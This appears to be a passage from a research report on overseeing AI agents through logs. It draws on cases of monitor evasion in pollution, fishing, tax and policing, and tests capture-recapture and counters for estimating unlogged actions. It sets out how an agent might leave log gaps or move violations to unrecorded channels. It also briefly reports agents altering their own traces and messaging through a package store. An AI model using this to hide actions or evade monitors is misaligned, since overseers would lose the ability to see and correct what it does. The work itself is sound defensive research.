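An agent that can hide a violation by leaving a gap avoids the ordinary penalty *P*, so the overseer needs a separate penalty, *G*, for the gap itself. The agent gets *g* − *G* from a hidden violation, which means *G* must be at least *g*. If accidents happen, it must be slightly higher, because an agent that complies also pays *G* at the accident rate, *a*. A hidden violation stops paying when:

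*G* ≥ *g* / (1 − *a*)

With a gain of 10 and an accident rate of 5%, the penalty has to be about 10.5 to deter violations. If it works, only honest agents incur it. Among 1,000 honest agents, about 50 would be penalized in each period, for a total of 526. Cutting the accident rate to 1% would reduce that total to 101.

The penalty for a gap can be smaller if attempts to leave one sometimes fail. If a violator succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves a record that brings a penalty of 50, the gap penalty needs to be only about 5.9. But if the overseer checks only a 20% sample for gaps, a gap penalty near 10 will not deter the agent. A program can often check every log for missing entries, even when nobody has time to read them all.

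A company can penalize an incomplete log by rejecting the work rather than imposing a fine. Rejection removes the agent's gain if the agent benefits only when the company accepts the work. It does not help if the agent has already sent a stolen file to somebody outside the company.

Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, reports that a seller who must compensate buyers for withheld information may disclose less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increase. In the model, buyers will pay a silent seller more for an asset because they may later receive compensation, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. The effect depends on buyers receiving the money and on expected damages staying below what the buyer overpaid. The result should not apply to an overseer whose opinion of an agent doesn't improve when the agent might later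 pay a fine.

A second side effect, more likely to trouble overseers, is that a team penalized for every gap in an optional log may stop keeping the log. Dahm, González and Porteiro find a similar effect in a model of an agency that fines firms for withholding information. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from gathering information. The overseer should make recording compulsory before it penalizes gaps.

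### Missed drug tests, lost trackers and deleted files

The World Anti-Doping Code punishes refusing a test more heavily than missing one. It requires top athletes in a testing pool to name a 60-minute period each day when testers can find them. Three missed tests or failures to file this information within 12 months count as a violation and usually bring a two-year ban, which can be reduced to as little as one year depending on the athlete's fault. An athlete who refuses a test outright can face four years, the usual ban for deliberate steroid use. A refusal has few innocent explanations, so it is treated much like an unlabelled box in Grossman's model, where buyers assume the worst.

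The allowance of two missed tests protects honest athletes well. Suppose testers visit an athlete six times a year, and the athlete accidentally misses each test with probability 5%. The chance of missing three or more is about 0.2%, while a rule that punished a single miss would punish 26% of such athletes every year. An athlete who avoids half of all tests has a 66% chance of missing three or more. But anybody can miss one or two tests a year without a ban, so the rule is a poor one where a single hidden act can do grave damage.

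The European Union's 2011 rules for fishing vessels required a substitute record when a vessel's satellite tracker failed. The master had to report the vessel's position by other means every four hours. After returning to port, the vessel could not leave again until the tracker worked or the authorities gave permission. An honest master therefore lost some time but was not fined for the breakdown. Going silent was no longer allowed, so a master who wanted to hide the vessel's location had to report false positions, which a patrol boat or aircraft could disprove. A vessel could still fish in a closed area and leave in the four hours between reports.

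Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, applies when a party permanently loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

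The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that carelessness does not suggest that the lost evidence was unfavourable. This fits the arithmetic above, because if a careless company loses favourable and unfavourable e-mails at the same rate, the loss of an e-mail is no evidence of whether it was favourable. But intent is hard to prove, so a company that makes a deliberate deletion look careless may avoid the presumption. An overseer who cannot establish intent will usually do better by penalising every gap modestly or requiring a substitute record.

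### Police body cameras

Police body cameras are a case where the monitored agent can control the recorder. In 2016 Barak Ariel and colleagues published *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras are driven by officer discretion*, an analysis of ten randomised trials. The trials' protocol required officers to keep their cameras on throughout their encounters with the public. Across all the trials, cameras had no clear effect on the use of force. Compared with shifts without cameras, force was 37% lower where officers followed the protocol and 71% higher where they chose when to record.

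These two figures are weaker evidence than the trials they come from, because the researchers randomly assigned the cameras but not whether officers followed the protocol. Officers who ignored it may have differed in other ways, or may have switched their cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent.

Later work found less benefit from cameras in general. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) detected no effect on the use of force or on complaints in a trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC. In a 2020 review of 30 studies, Cynthia Lum and colleagues also found no consistent effect on force. They concluded that restricting officers' discretion over recording might reduce force, but that this needed more research.

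Restricting officers' discretion also makes missing footage easier to interpret. Missing footage of a violent arrest could have many explanations if officers may record when they like, but it is more suspicious if they must record every arrest and their cameras rarely fail. Some cameras start automatically when an officer draws a weapon, which removes the officer's choice when a recording is especially important.

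### What a tamper-evident log proves

A tamper-evident log, such as one that links its entries with the fingerprints described earlier, shows whether anyone has changed an entry after it was written. But as Theodoro points out, an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap in such a chain. If an agent's fiftieth action never produced an entry, the log links the next action's entry to entry 49 and still passes every check.

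If somebody removes the last 20 entries from such a log, the remaining ones still match one another. The overseer can detect the removal by regularly storing the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

A trusted counter can help reveal missing entries by numbering each action before the recorder writes its entry. A lost entry then leaves a gap in the numbers, but an action that bypasses the counter does not. The recorder can also write an entry every minute to show that it is still running. An hour with 60 of these entries and no recorded actions suggests that the agent was idle, while an hour with no entries at all suggests that the recorder stopped.

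Nian and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the stages of an agent's work. If the log has no entry for an approval, the agent may have skipped the approval or the recorder may have missed it. They suggest that marking the start and end of each stage may be necessary to tell these cases apart, but regard the measurement as an open problem.

Tamper-evident logging is fast enough for most agents. Nian and colleagues report tests in which checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. At that rate, 1,000 actions would take about eight seconds longer.

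AI agents have altered their own traces in tests, so the program that writes the record should run where the agent cannot stop it, change its settings or edit its entries. If violators can leave gaps only by accident, and do so as often as honest agents, a gap is no longer evidence against an agent. In the example with 10,000 agents, suppose accidents cause gaps 5% of the time. Five violators and 495 honest agents would then have gaps, so an agent with a gap would have a 1% chance of being a violator, the same as any other agent. The records would capture 95% of violations instead of 10%. The overseer can then drop the penalty for gaps, because keeping it would punish honest agents for accidents without deterring anybody.

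## Signs that activity has moved to unrecorded channels

An agent that cannot tamper with a record can still act where nobody keeps one. The overseer then has a complete log of a channel that the agent no longer uses for violations. Evidence of the move has to come from outside that log, such as from satellite data, a second set of accounts or the damage itself.

Researchers have used such sources to study polluters, taxpayers and fishing fleets. The table shows how the signs they found might appear at the company whose agent can send files by e-mail, chat, uploads and scripts.

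| Sign | How it might look at the company | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A jump at the edge of coverage | Fewer customer files leave by upload on days when the company records uploads | The company records uploads mostly on quiet days |
| Gaps timed to events | The log often stops just before a large transfer | Large transfers overload the recorder |
| Offsetting changes on an unrecorded line | Attachments sent by e-mail fall by 100 a week, and uploads rise by 100 | A software update makes uploading easier |
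| A quiet channel without better outcomes | E-mail violations fall to zero, but just as many customer files turn up outside | The files left before recording began |

### A jump at the edge of coverage

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many stations measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution hardly varied among the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day. In months after a county's fine-particle level had exceeded the annual limit, the gap was more than 7%.

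Weekend traffic cannot explain the gap, because a six-day schedule falls on every day of the week equally often. Zou also found no gap around stations that measured every day, or around more than 800 stations that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap closed at 490 sites after they stopped monitoring on the six-day schedule.

These closures also help to show whether pollution had moved from monitored days to the others. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and changed little on the other five. If pollution had been moved to those five days, it should have fallen on them once the monitor was gone. Polluters seem to have cut back for a day at a time without making up for it later. This is not displacement as defined here, although it produces the same sign.

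The readings were still misleading. If the 7% gap lasted all year and pollution at ground level followed the same pattern, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 14.6, just under the annual limit of 15.

Local governments may have coordinated some of the cuts. They issue air quality warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue them on monitored days. Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Governments had a motive, because the EPA penalises counties for high readings, and they had recent pollution figures that factories rarely see.

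The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, so it would miss pollution that a factory postponed until the evening. It also measures the whole column of air over a square ten kilometres wide, not the air at the monitor. But these limits do not explain why the gap follows the monitoring calendar.

At stations that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Measuring more often may help, though Zou found some response around one-in-three-day stations that had no daily monitor nearby. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. An unpredictable schedule might bring some of the same benefit for less money, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would be harder to administer.

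Monitoring coverage can also end at a physical location. For example, a station on a river measures pollution from upstream but not from factories just below it. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared firms on either side of 161 Chinese stations between 2000 and 2007. They measured emissions by chemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in waste water. Among polluting firms, those just upstream emitted 52 to 57% less than those just downstream. The upstream firms were also at least 24% less productive, largely because they had spent money on cleaner processes and treatment equipment.

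The timing of the productivity gap helps to rule out a pre-existing difference. There was almost no gap from 2000 to 2002, and it appeared in 2003, when the central government began to link local officials' promotions to water readings. He et al. found no such gap in industries that pollute little, which makes a general economic difference between the two sides unlikely. Engineers had also chosen the stations' locations before the readings had political consequences, mainly for the river's depth, speed and width.

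The gap alone does not show whether upstream firms became cleaner or downstream firms became dirtier. To find out, He and colleagues replaced the downstream firms with similar firms far from any station and compared productivity again. They found no significant spillover from one side of the stations to the other. Polluting firms also did not gather downstream during the study period, though relocation became more evident in later data. So at first, officials mostly made upstream firms clean up and left downstream firms alone.

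*The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) found that uneven regulation along the Yangtze pushed economic activity upstream, where its pollution did more damage to places downstream. Large factories take time to move, so an overseer who looks for displacement only in the first year may miss it.

A larger jump at the edge of coverage can also be a sign that better recorders have made the record harder to manipulate. The productivity gap was particularly wide around automated stations, whose readings are harder to alter. He and colleagues suggest that officials had been altering the readings from manual stations, and that once they could no longer do so, they had more reason to clean up the firms just upstream.

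### Gaps timed to events

On 9 September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey and caused a five-day traffic jam. A nearby air monitor in Jersey City was off at the time, during a 13-day outage that was its longest in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, but the timing made people suspect that somebody had switched the monitor off.

One incident could be a coincidence, so Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stop more often around the warnings that many local governments issue when they forecast bad air. Monitors should stop more often at those times if the governments avoid recording bad air. The Jersey City monitor normally produced readings on 88% of scheduled days. That share was ten percentage points lower in the weeks around 21 warnings, and nearly 29 points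 lower on the day of the warning and the day before.

To check whether this could be chance, Mu and colleagues assigned the warnings to random dates 5,000 times. In 1.4% of these trials, the change was as extreme as the real one. They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties.

The test flagged 11.7% of the monitors, or about 159. At the test's threshold, chance alone should flag about 68. The excess of roughly 90 consisted mostly of monitors that stopped more often around warnings. The test cannot identify which flagged monitors belong to the excess, so it can help choose which monitors to investigate but is not proof against any one of them.

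The locations of the flagged monitors make pure chance an even less likely explanation. About 60% of them were in 14 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, where 23 of the 86 monitors tested were flagged. Monitors in counties that had failed a federal air standard were more likely to be flagged.

Mu and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Three types of machine-learning model could not predict missing readings from the weather, which counts against the idea that bad weather caused both the poor air and broken equipment. A monitor that misses high readings should make warnings less likely, so the missing data probably did not trigger them. EPA officials suggested that local agencies might be servicing monitors to prepare them for a spell of bad air. Mu and colleagues replied that any such maintenance had made the monitors miss the worst days.

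They also estimated what the flagged monitors had missed, using nearby monitors and a model based partly on satellite data. The estimate from nearby monitors put fine-particle levels above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days. At the flagged monitors, missing days had more high-pollution readings than recorded days, while at other monitors the two were similar. This comparison supports the test because it does not depend on the dates of the warnings.

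The EPA generally allows each monitor to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a three-month period, and ignores the missing days. A US programme to reduce acid rain is stricter about gaps. If a power plant has recorded less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide emissions, the regulator fills a gap with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. The plant then has little to gain from switching off its monitor when emissions are high.

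Fishing crews can also switch off a recorder. Many vessels carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) examined gaps in these broadcasts more than 50 nautical miles from shore between 2017 and 2019. Using a set of rules, they identified 55,368 gaps that looked deliberate. These hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity, or about 3% if each gap counts for at most two weeks.

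The gaps clustered near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take catch from fishing vessels at sea, and around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. A crew might switch off its transponder near that boundary to enter a foreign zone without permission. But vessels also fish heavily just outside these zones, so some clustering would occur anyway. Welch and colleagues therefore compared each area's share of suspected shutdowns with its share of fishing. In the waters beside the zones of Argentina, Russia and Peru, the share of suspected shutdowns was larger.

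In other places, crews seem to have been hiding from someone other than the authorities. Tuna vessels switched off their tracking devices more often in waters with many pirates. Trawlers off Alaska had many gaps in their tracking records, but US authorities could still follow them through a separate system, so the crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Before an overseer treats a gap as evasion, it should check whether the agent has also disappeared from the records that only the overseer can see.

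One crew switched off their vessel's transponder but left another running on their fishing gear. Signals from the gear showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship while the vessel's own transponder was off, and the country where the vessel was registered confirmed that the crew had transferred their catch.

Computer intruders sometimes create gaps in logs. The security company Sophos reported in November 2023 that logs were missing in nearly 42% of the attacks it had studied, and that attackers had disabled or erased them in 82% of those cases, which is about a third of all the attacks. Logs can also be missing because an organisation never switched them on or deleted them to save space. The 82% figure comes only from computers that had been attacked, so it is not the probability that an intruder caused a missing log on an ordinary computer.

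### Ships that were never on the record

A vessel missing from public tracking may never have appeared in it. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared satellite radar images of coastal waters with AIS broadcasts from 2017 to 2021 and found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. This is far above Welch and colleagues' 6% because Welch and colleagues counted only time lost by vessels that normally broadcast. Paolo and colleagues counted every vessel detected by radar but absent from public tracking, including those not required to carry a transponder and those in areas with poor reception.

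The 72 to 76% therefore measures what public tracking misses, and most of it may not involve evasion. A change over time is better evidence that activity has moved. Off the west coast of the Korean peninsula, untracked fishing peaked every May, during China's moratorium on fishing in its own waters. This suggests that some crews went there when they could not fish at home, though the radar images do not identify individual boats.

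In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) detected industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Public tracking missed 67% of the vessels they detected, and 80% in the areas with the strictest category of protection.

If the share of untracked vessels in an area rises after a fishing ban, crews could be switching off their transponders to fish there illegally. The tracked vessels could also be obeying the ban and leaving. Suppose an area has 40 tracked and 60 untracked vessels, and a ban drives away 25 of the tracked ones. The untracked share rises from 60% to 80%, although no crew has switched off its transponder and no untracked vessel has arrived. An overseer should therefore compare the number of unrecorded actions before and after a change, as well as their share.

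Other evidence suggests that strict bans leave little fishing of either kind. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in areas that prohibit industrial fishing, one-ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. This is compatible with Seguin and colleagues' 47%, because their study also covered protected areas with weaker rules, and an area counts towards the 47% even if it has very few vessels.

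The ban may not fully explain the low density. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* argues that these areas look effective because few boats fished there to begin with. Seguin and colleagues likewise found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more than its category of protection.

*Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* found that vessels that broadcast their positions and vessels that didn't fished in similar parts of the open ocean. It found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati. If crews were switching off their transponders to reach forbidden grounds in those regions, the untracked vessels should have been in different places from the tracked ones.

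### Costs that rose with revenue

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority wrote to almost 8,000 firms whose declared revenue was lower than the amount reported by their customers, banks and other third parties. It asked them to correct their returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the original returns with the corrected ones.

Only 11 to 19% of the firms filed a new return, depending on the year. When the letter stated the third-party figure, firms that raised their revenue added about 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But firms that raised revenue also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of revenue they added. On a discrepancy of $100,000, a typical firm that raised its revenue would have declared $93,000 more revenue and about $89,300 more in costs, so its taxable profit would have risen by only about $3,700.

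The tax authority had a record of much of the firms' revenue but could check only some of their costs. Firms made many of the changes on lines that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". An official who looked only at declared revenue would have concluded that the letters had worked very well.

The letters for the 2008 tax year did not state the third-party figure. Firms that raised their declared revenue in response added only 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, and only 6% of the firms that filed new returns matched the figure exactly, compared with more than a third in later years. Telling firms the figure led them to declare more revenue, but it also showed them how little they could declare without being caught. Because the third-party records were incomplete, a firm that matched them may still have been hiding revenue.

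The tax years were over before the letters went out, so changes in business cannot explain the results. Carrillo and colleagues also doubt that most firms were correcting honest mistakes. Of the firms that received letters, 28% had reported no revenue, and more than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000. If firms had forgotten some of their sales and the related costs, the profit margin on the added business should have resembled the margin they had reported before, but the two margins showed no such relationship.

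Some of the added costs may have been real. A very low profit on large sales attracts auditors, so a firm that hides revenue has a reason to leave out real costs too. About 26% of all returns in Ecuador declared lower costs than third-party records showed. Only a full audit could separate the real costs from the invented ones, and the letters were meant to reduce the need for such audits.

### A channel that goes quiet

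A drop in violations on a recorded channel is an improvement only if the harm also drops. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies Chinese cities where outside firms run the air monitoring stations. After a reform, these firms became more likely to win other contracts from the cities they monitored. After such a contract, reported pollution at the city's stations fell by 6%, but satellite measurements of pollution did not change.

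The most likely explanation is that the readings had become less accurate. Cities could have cleaned up the air right next to their stations, where the effect would be too local for a satellite to detect, but this is unlikely because environmental enforcement around the stations weakened after the contracts. The pollution had probably not moved either. An overseer who sees recorded activity fall in a channel should therefore check the recorder before looking for another channel.

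US securities rules require brokers to keep their staff's business messages, but recorded channels at banks carried too few of them because many staff used text messages and WhatsApp on their own phones. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $125 million for failing to keep such messages. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total. By November 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

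These cases show that much business took place on unrecorded channels, but not that staff were trying to avoid being recorded. The firms broke the rules by failing to keep the messages, whatever the messages contained, and many people text because their clients do. Better evidence of evasion would be a conversation that began on a recorded channel and moved to a private phone when it reached a sensitive subject.

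The number of fines is also a poor measure of how much activity is unrecorded, because it depends on enforcement policy. In September 2024, the SEC imposed no fine on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported and corrected its own violations. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, used the case to urge the SEC to reconsider its approach, and Uyeda became its acting chairman the following January. Fewer fines after such a change would not show that staff had gone back to recorded channels.

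### Crime that does not move around the corner

Police often concentrate patrols on the few streets where most crime occurs, which is called hot-spot policing. Hot-spot policing would achieve little if offenders simply moved to the next street. In 2019 Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of the practice, and crime fell noticeably in 62 of those tests. Where the studies measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise.

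A 2006 study in Jersey City, led by David Weisburd, tested whether crime would move when police concentrated on one area known for drug dealing and another known for prostitution. Researchers observed the surrounding blocks and found that they improved along with the targeted areas. Offenders said that moving would take effort and could be dangerous. Dealers risked entering a rival's territory, and prostitutes risked losing regular clients.

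Nearby areas can also benefit because offenders do not know exactly where the extra patrols end. An offender who notices more police on one street may avoid the next street as well. This effect should weaken if the police publish a patrol map or if offenders have time to work out the boundaries.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. In 2016, the city of Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive extra patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Christopher Blattman and colleagues found that property crime seemed to move to neighbouring streets, while there were signs that murder and rape fell across the city. A thief can look for another target a street away, but many violent crimes arise from a particular quarrel or encounter. A single total for all crimes could have made the movement of thefts hard to see.

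Most of these studies also measure displacement only within a few blocks, so they would miss a burglar who crossed the city or took up online fraud. This is a larger problem for computer systems, where the closest substitute for a channel may be in a different part of the system. An agent that stops using e-mail may turn to a shared package store, which OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages in July 2026.

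### When an agent will move

The field studies suggest that displacement depends heavily on how hard it is to switch. Let *s* be the agent's loss from switching to an unrecorded channel, whether in effort, delay or a smaller gain. The agent can get *g* − *ydP* by violating on the recorded channel, *g* − *s* by violating on the unrecorded one, or zero by complying. It moves if *s* is smaller than both *g* and *ydP*.

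Suppose a violation is worth 10, the penalty is 50, and a reviewer always recognises a violation. The table shows what the agent does at two recording rates.

| Cost of switching | Recording rate of 10% | Recording rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moves | Moves |
| 6 | Violates on the recorded channel | Moves |
| 12 | Violates on the recorded channel | Complies |

If switching channels lowers the agent's payoff by 6, tripling the recording rate makes things worse for the overseer. The overseer used to catch one violation in ten and now catches none, because they have all moved to the unrecorded channel. The recorded channel then looks exactly as it does in the bottom row, where the agent complies. The overseer can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the unrecorded channel or at the harm.

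The cases above differ in roughly the way this rule predicts, although nobody measured *s* directly.

| Case | How hard it was to switch | What the agent knew about coverage | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns in Ecuador | Very easy: fill in another line | In later letters, the exact figure on record | Offset almost all the added revenue |
| AIS on fishing vessels | Easy: turn off a transponder | The crew controls the transponder | Gaps near boundaries and cargo ships |
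| Factories on Chinese rivers | Hard: move the factory | Officials knew which firms a station could detect | Cleaned up upstream, with little relocation at first |
| Street crime in Jersey City | Hard: leave familiar ground and clients | Roughly where the police were | Little displacement, with benefits nearby |

Zou's polluters fit this pattern less well. Pollution did not rise on unmonitored days, although the polluters knew the monitoring schedule and might easily have postponed some activity by a day. Temporary cuts, such as less driving during a warning, may have been easier to arrange than a regular shift in production. An agent that knows what is monitored and has an easy substitute can shift its activity, but it may still find it easier to do less for a while.

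When two tools do the same job, *s* is close to zero, so the overseer should record close substitutes together. Suppose the company's agent loses 1 by switching between e-mail and chat, but 12 by switching to scripts, because it would have to write and test a program. A violation is again worth 10 and the penalty is 50. If the company recorded 30% of e-mails alone, the agent would commit the violation over chat. If it also recorded 30% of chat messages, scripts would be the only unrecorded channel, and the agent would comply because switching to them would lose it more than the violation is worth.

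## Estimating the actions that no log holds

An overseer with two incomplete logs of the same agent can sometimes use the overlap between them to estimate how many actions both logs missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a company's telemetry, the stream of records that its programs send out as they work, holds 80 of an agent's actions. The company also compares its files and outgoing mail before and after the agent's shift, and this record of the end state shows 60 actions. Both logs hold 40 of the same actions. Telemetry therefore caught 40 of the 60 actions in the end-state record, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of everything the agent did, its 80 entries imply a total of:

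80 × 60 / 40 = 120

The two logs together hold 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different actions, so about 20 are in neither.

This works only if the two logs miss actions independently. Suppose the agent took 120 actions, but an outage made both logs lose many of the same records, so that 50 of their entries overlap instead of 40. The estimate falls to 96. The logs hold 90 different actions between them, so only six appear to be missing when the true number is 30.

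A channel that neither log covers is a bigger problem for the estimate. If the agent took another 50 actions through such a channel, the true total would be 170, but the estimate would stay at 120, as it would if the agent had taken 5,000 actions there.

### Capture-recapture on AI agents' logs

Theodoro tested the method on AI agents in five studies, and registered the calculation and pass mark for each in advance. A 95% interval is a range that should contain the true count 95 times in 100. To pass, the method's 95% intervals had to contain the true count at least 90% of the time.

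In the first four studies, an agent worked through queues of office or infrastructure tickets. Three complete logs recorded its work: its own trace, a gateway log and the end state. In simulations, Theodoro deleted entries from these logs and estimated the total number of actions from the remaining entries. With three logs, a statistical model can account for the tendency of some pairs of logs to miss the same actions.

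When the logs lost entries one at a time and the entries for each action could be matched exactly, the interval contained the true count about 95% of the time. The table shows the results when one of these conditions failed.

| What went wrong | Intervals containing the true count | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact matching, office tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Inexact matching, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
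| A batch tool that no log itemised | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Logs lost all of a script's entries together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Losses were a fifth higher for actions the end state did not show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time | 55.9% | 95.2% |

The last two rows come from tests that Theodoro added after the registered ones.

Inexact matching here treats two entries as the same action because they describe the same effect. An agent often does the same thing twice, so some matches are false and the logs seem to overlap more than they do. The office test first passed with 94.0%, but fell below the pass mark when Theodoro repeated it with 30 new sets of random losses. Identification numbers prevent false matches as long as the entries carrying them are genuine. When a twentieth of the entries in all three logs were duplicates, only 9.4% of intervals contained the true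 count.

The agent ran 86% of its actions through the batch tool. The intervals in that study averaged 334 actions wide, compared with 39 when the agent had no such tool. An overseer with only one set of logs would have no normal width for comparison, so it could not recognize the wider intervals as a warning. Adding a record for each scripted operation brought the success rate back to 94.9%.

Losses that depend on the action are harder to notice because the intervals hardly widen. The success rate fell to 64.7% with a tenth more loss among the actions that the end state did not show. It recovered to 90.7% when the extra loss reached four-fifths, but only because the average interval had grown to about 1,900 actions.

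Theodoro partly corrected for losses in blocks by widening the interval according to how much the pattern of records varied between sessions. This raised the success rate for office tickets to about 95%, but made the interval two and a half to three times as wide. It helped little when all three logs of a session shared the same unusually high or low loss rate.

### The live test

The fifth study used real losses. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions along separate routes to one server, whose ledger recorded the true number of actions. Each program sent telemetry, and the receiving system kept an access log. In each of the 300 main runs, which lasted about two minutes, Theodoro shut down the relays carrying both types of log for 15 to 45 seconds. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from both types of log.

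The estimate came from combining the telemetry and the access log into one list and comparing that list with the end state, using the same arithmetic as the example above. The end state lacked about two-fifths of the actions because later tickets had reversed or overwritten them. Even so, the estimate was typically within four actions of the true total. Counting every action in any log gave a total about 23 too low on average.

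The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs under rules fixed in advance, mostly because the laptop running the test had fallen behind schedule. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, or 89.7%, which does not establish that the method meets the 90% mark. Twenty of the 23 had full records, and the interval was right in 19 of them. Counting those 19 as successes and the other four as failures gives 288 of 300, or 96%. This calculation was not planned in advance, but it is probably the better guide, since the lost logs do not seem to have caused the exclusions.

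Without the end state, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. The same outage had hit both the telemetry and the access log, so their overlap was little help in estimating what both had lost. A second telemetry system may add very little if its records go through the same relay.

The study had no adversary and used one test set-up. Its runs reused the same 216 recorded sessions, so they were not fully independent. The sessions in each run started at different times, which probably helped the estimate, because the end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session and 81% of those from the last fifth. If all of a company's agents started at nine o'clock and an outage removed the first fifth of every session, Theodoro's figures imply that the estimate would be too low by about one action for every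 three lost.

### Six conditions

Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions:

1. The overseer has no trusted counter of every action. With one, it could read the total instead of estimating it.
2. Entries for the same action can be matched exactly, for example by a number that the agent cannot change.
3. At least two logs itemise every channel, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
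4. One record is of a different type, such as the end state alongside two telemetry logs.
5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

The estimate does not show when a condition fails, so the overseer has to check the design of the logging system. Theodoro's software can check a map of the logs for some faults, such as several logs arriving through one pipeline, but it cannot verify that the map is accurate.

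An agent that chooses channels to avoid being recorded is likely to break the third or fifth condition, because the actions missing from the logs then differ from the recorded ones. Capture-recapture is therefore better suited to measuring accidental losses than to finding hidden violations. Even with a correct estimate that 20 actions are missing, an investigator can't tell whether all 20 were routine edits or one of them deleted a database.

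### Counters

When every action passes through one point, the trusted counter described earlier is simpler, but gaps in its numbers do not reveal entries lost from the end of the log. If the agent took ten actions and the log contains 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, the gaps show that entries 3, 6 and 7 are missing, but not that 9 and 10 are. An overseer who can read the counter itself will see that it stands at 10. Otherwise, the overseer has to estimate how many entries are missing from the end.

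Theodoro compared such a counter with capture-recapture in simulations. The overseer saw only the numbers on surviving entries. Some figures differ slightly from those above because the random losses were different.

| How the logs lost or missed actions | Capture-recapture intervals containing the true count | Counter intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|---|
| One entry at a time | 95.2% | 94.4% |
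| More often for actions the end state did not show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| In blocks of 12 | 57.4% | 0% |
| At a rate shared by all of a session's logs | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| 5% of actions bypassed the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

When the counter numbers every action and the log loses entries independently, it does better than capture-recapture. Its intervals in the first row were also about a third narrower. The counter fails when actions bypass it, but capture-recapture can still count those actions if other logs hold them.

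*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) shows how a numbered log can lose its latest entries. The system approves or refuses an agent's tool calls, numbers each decision, and normally saves the entry to disk before it answers. Shaw ran it 70 times, introducing faults such as crashed databases and full storage, and the log contained all 125,112 decisions that had reached the agent's software.

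Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before saving them, and crashed it once in each of five runs. The log lost seven decisions in total, at least one in every run. The remaining entries were numbered without gaps, and the log still passed its tamper-evidence check each time. Shaw found the losses by comparing the log with the client's record of the answers it had received.

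The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client. An overseer who counted approvals as actions could therefore count actions that never happened. The study assumes that every action goes through the approval system, so it does not measure how many actions bypass that system.

### Planted test actions

Shaw's weakened database also showed that the checker could detect missing records, because it found the seven lost decisions. Without such a test, a checker that finds no missing records might just be unable to detect them. An overseer can test its own logs in the same way by taking known actions and seeing which appear.

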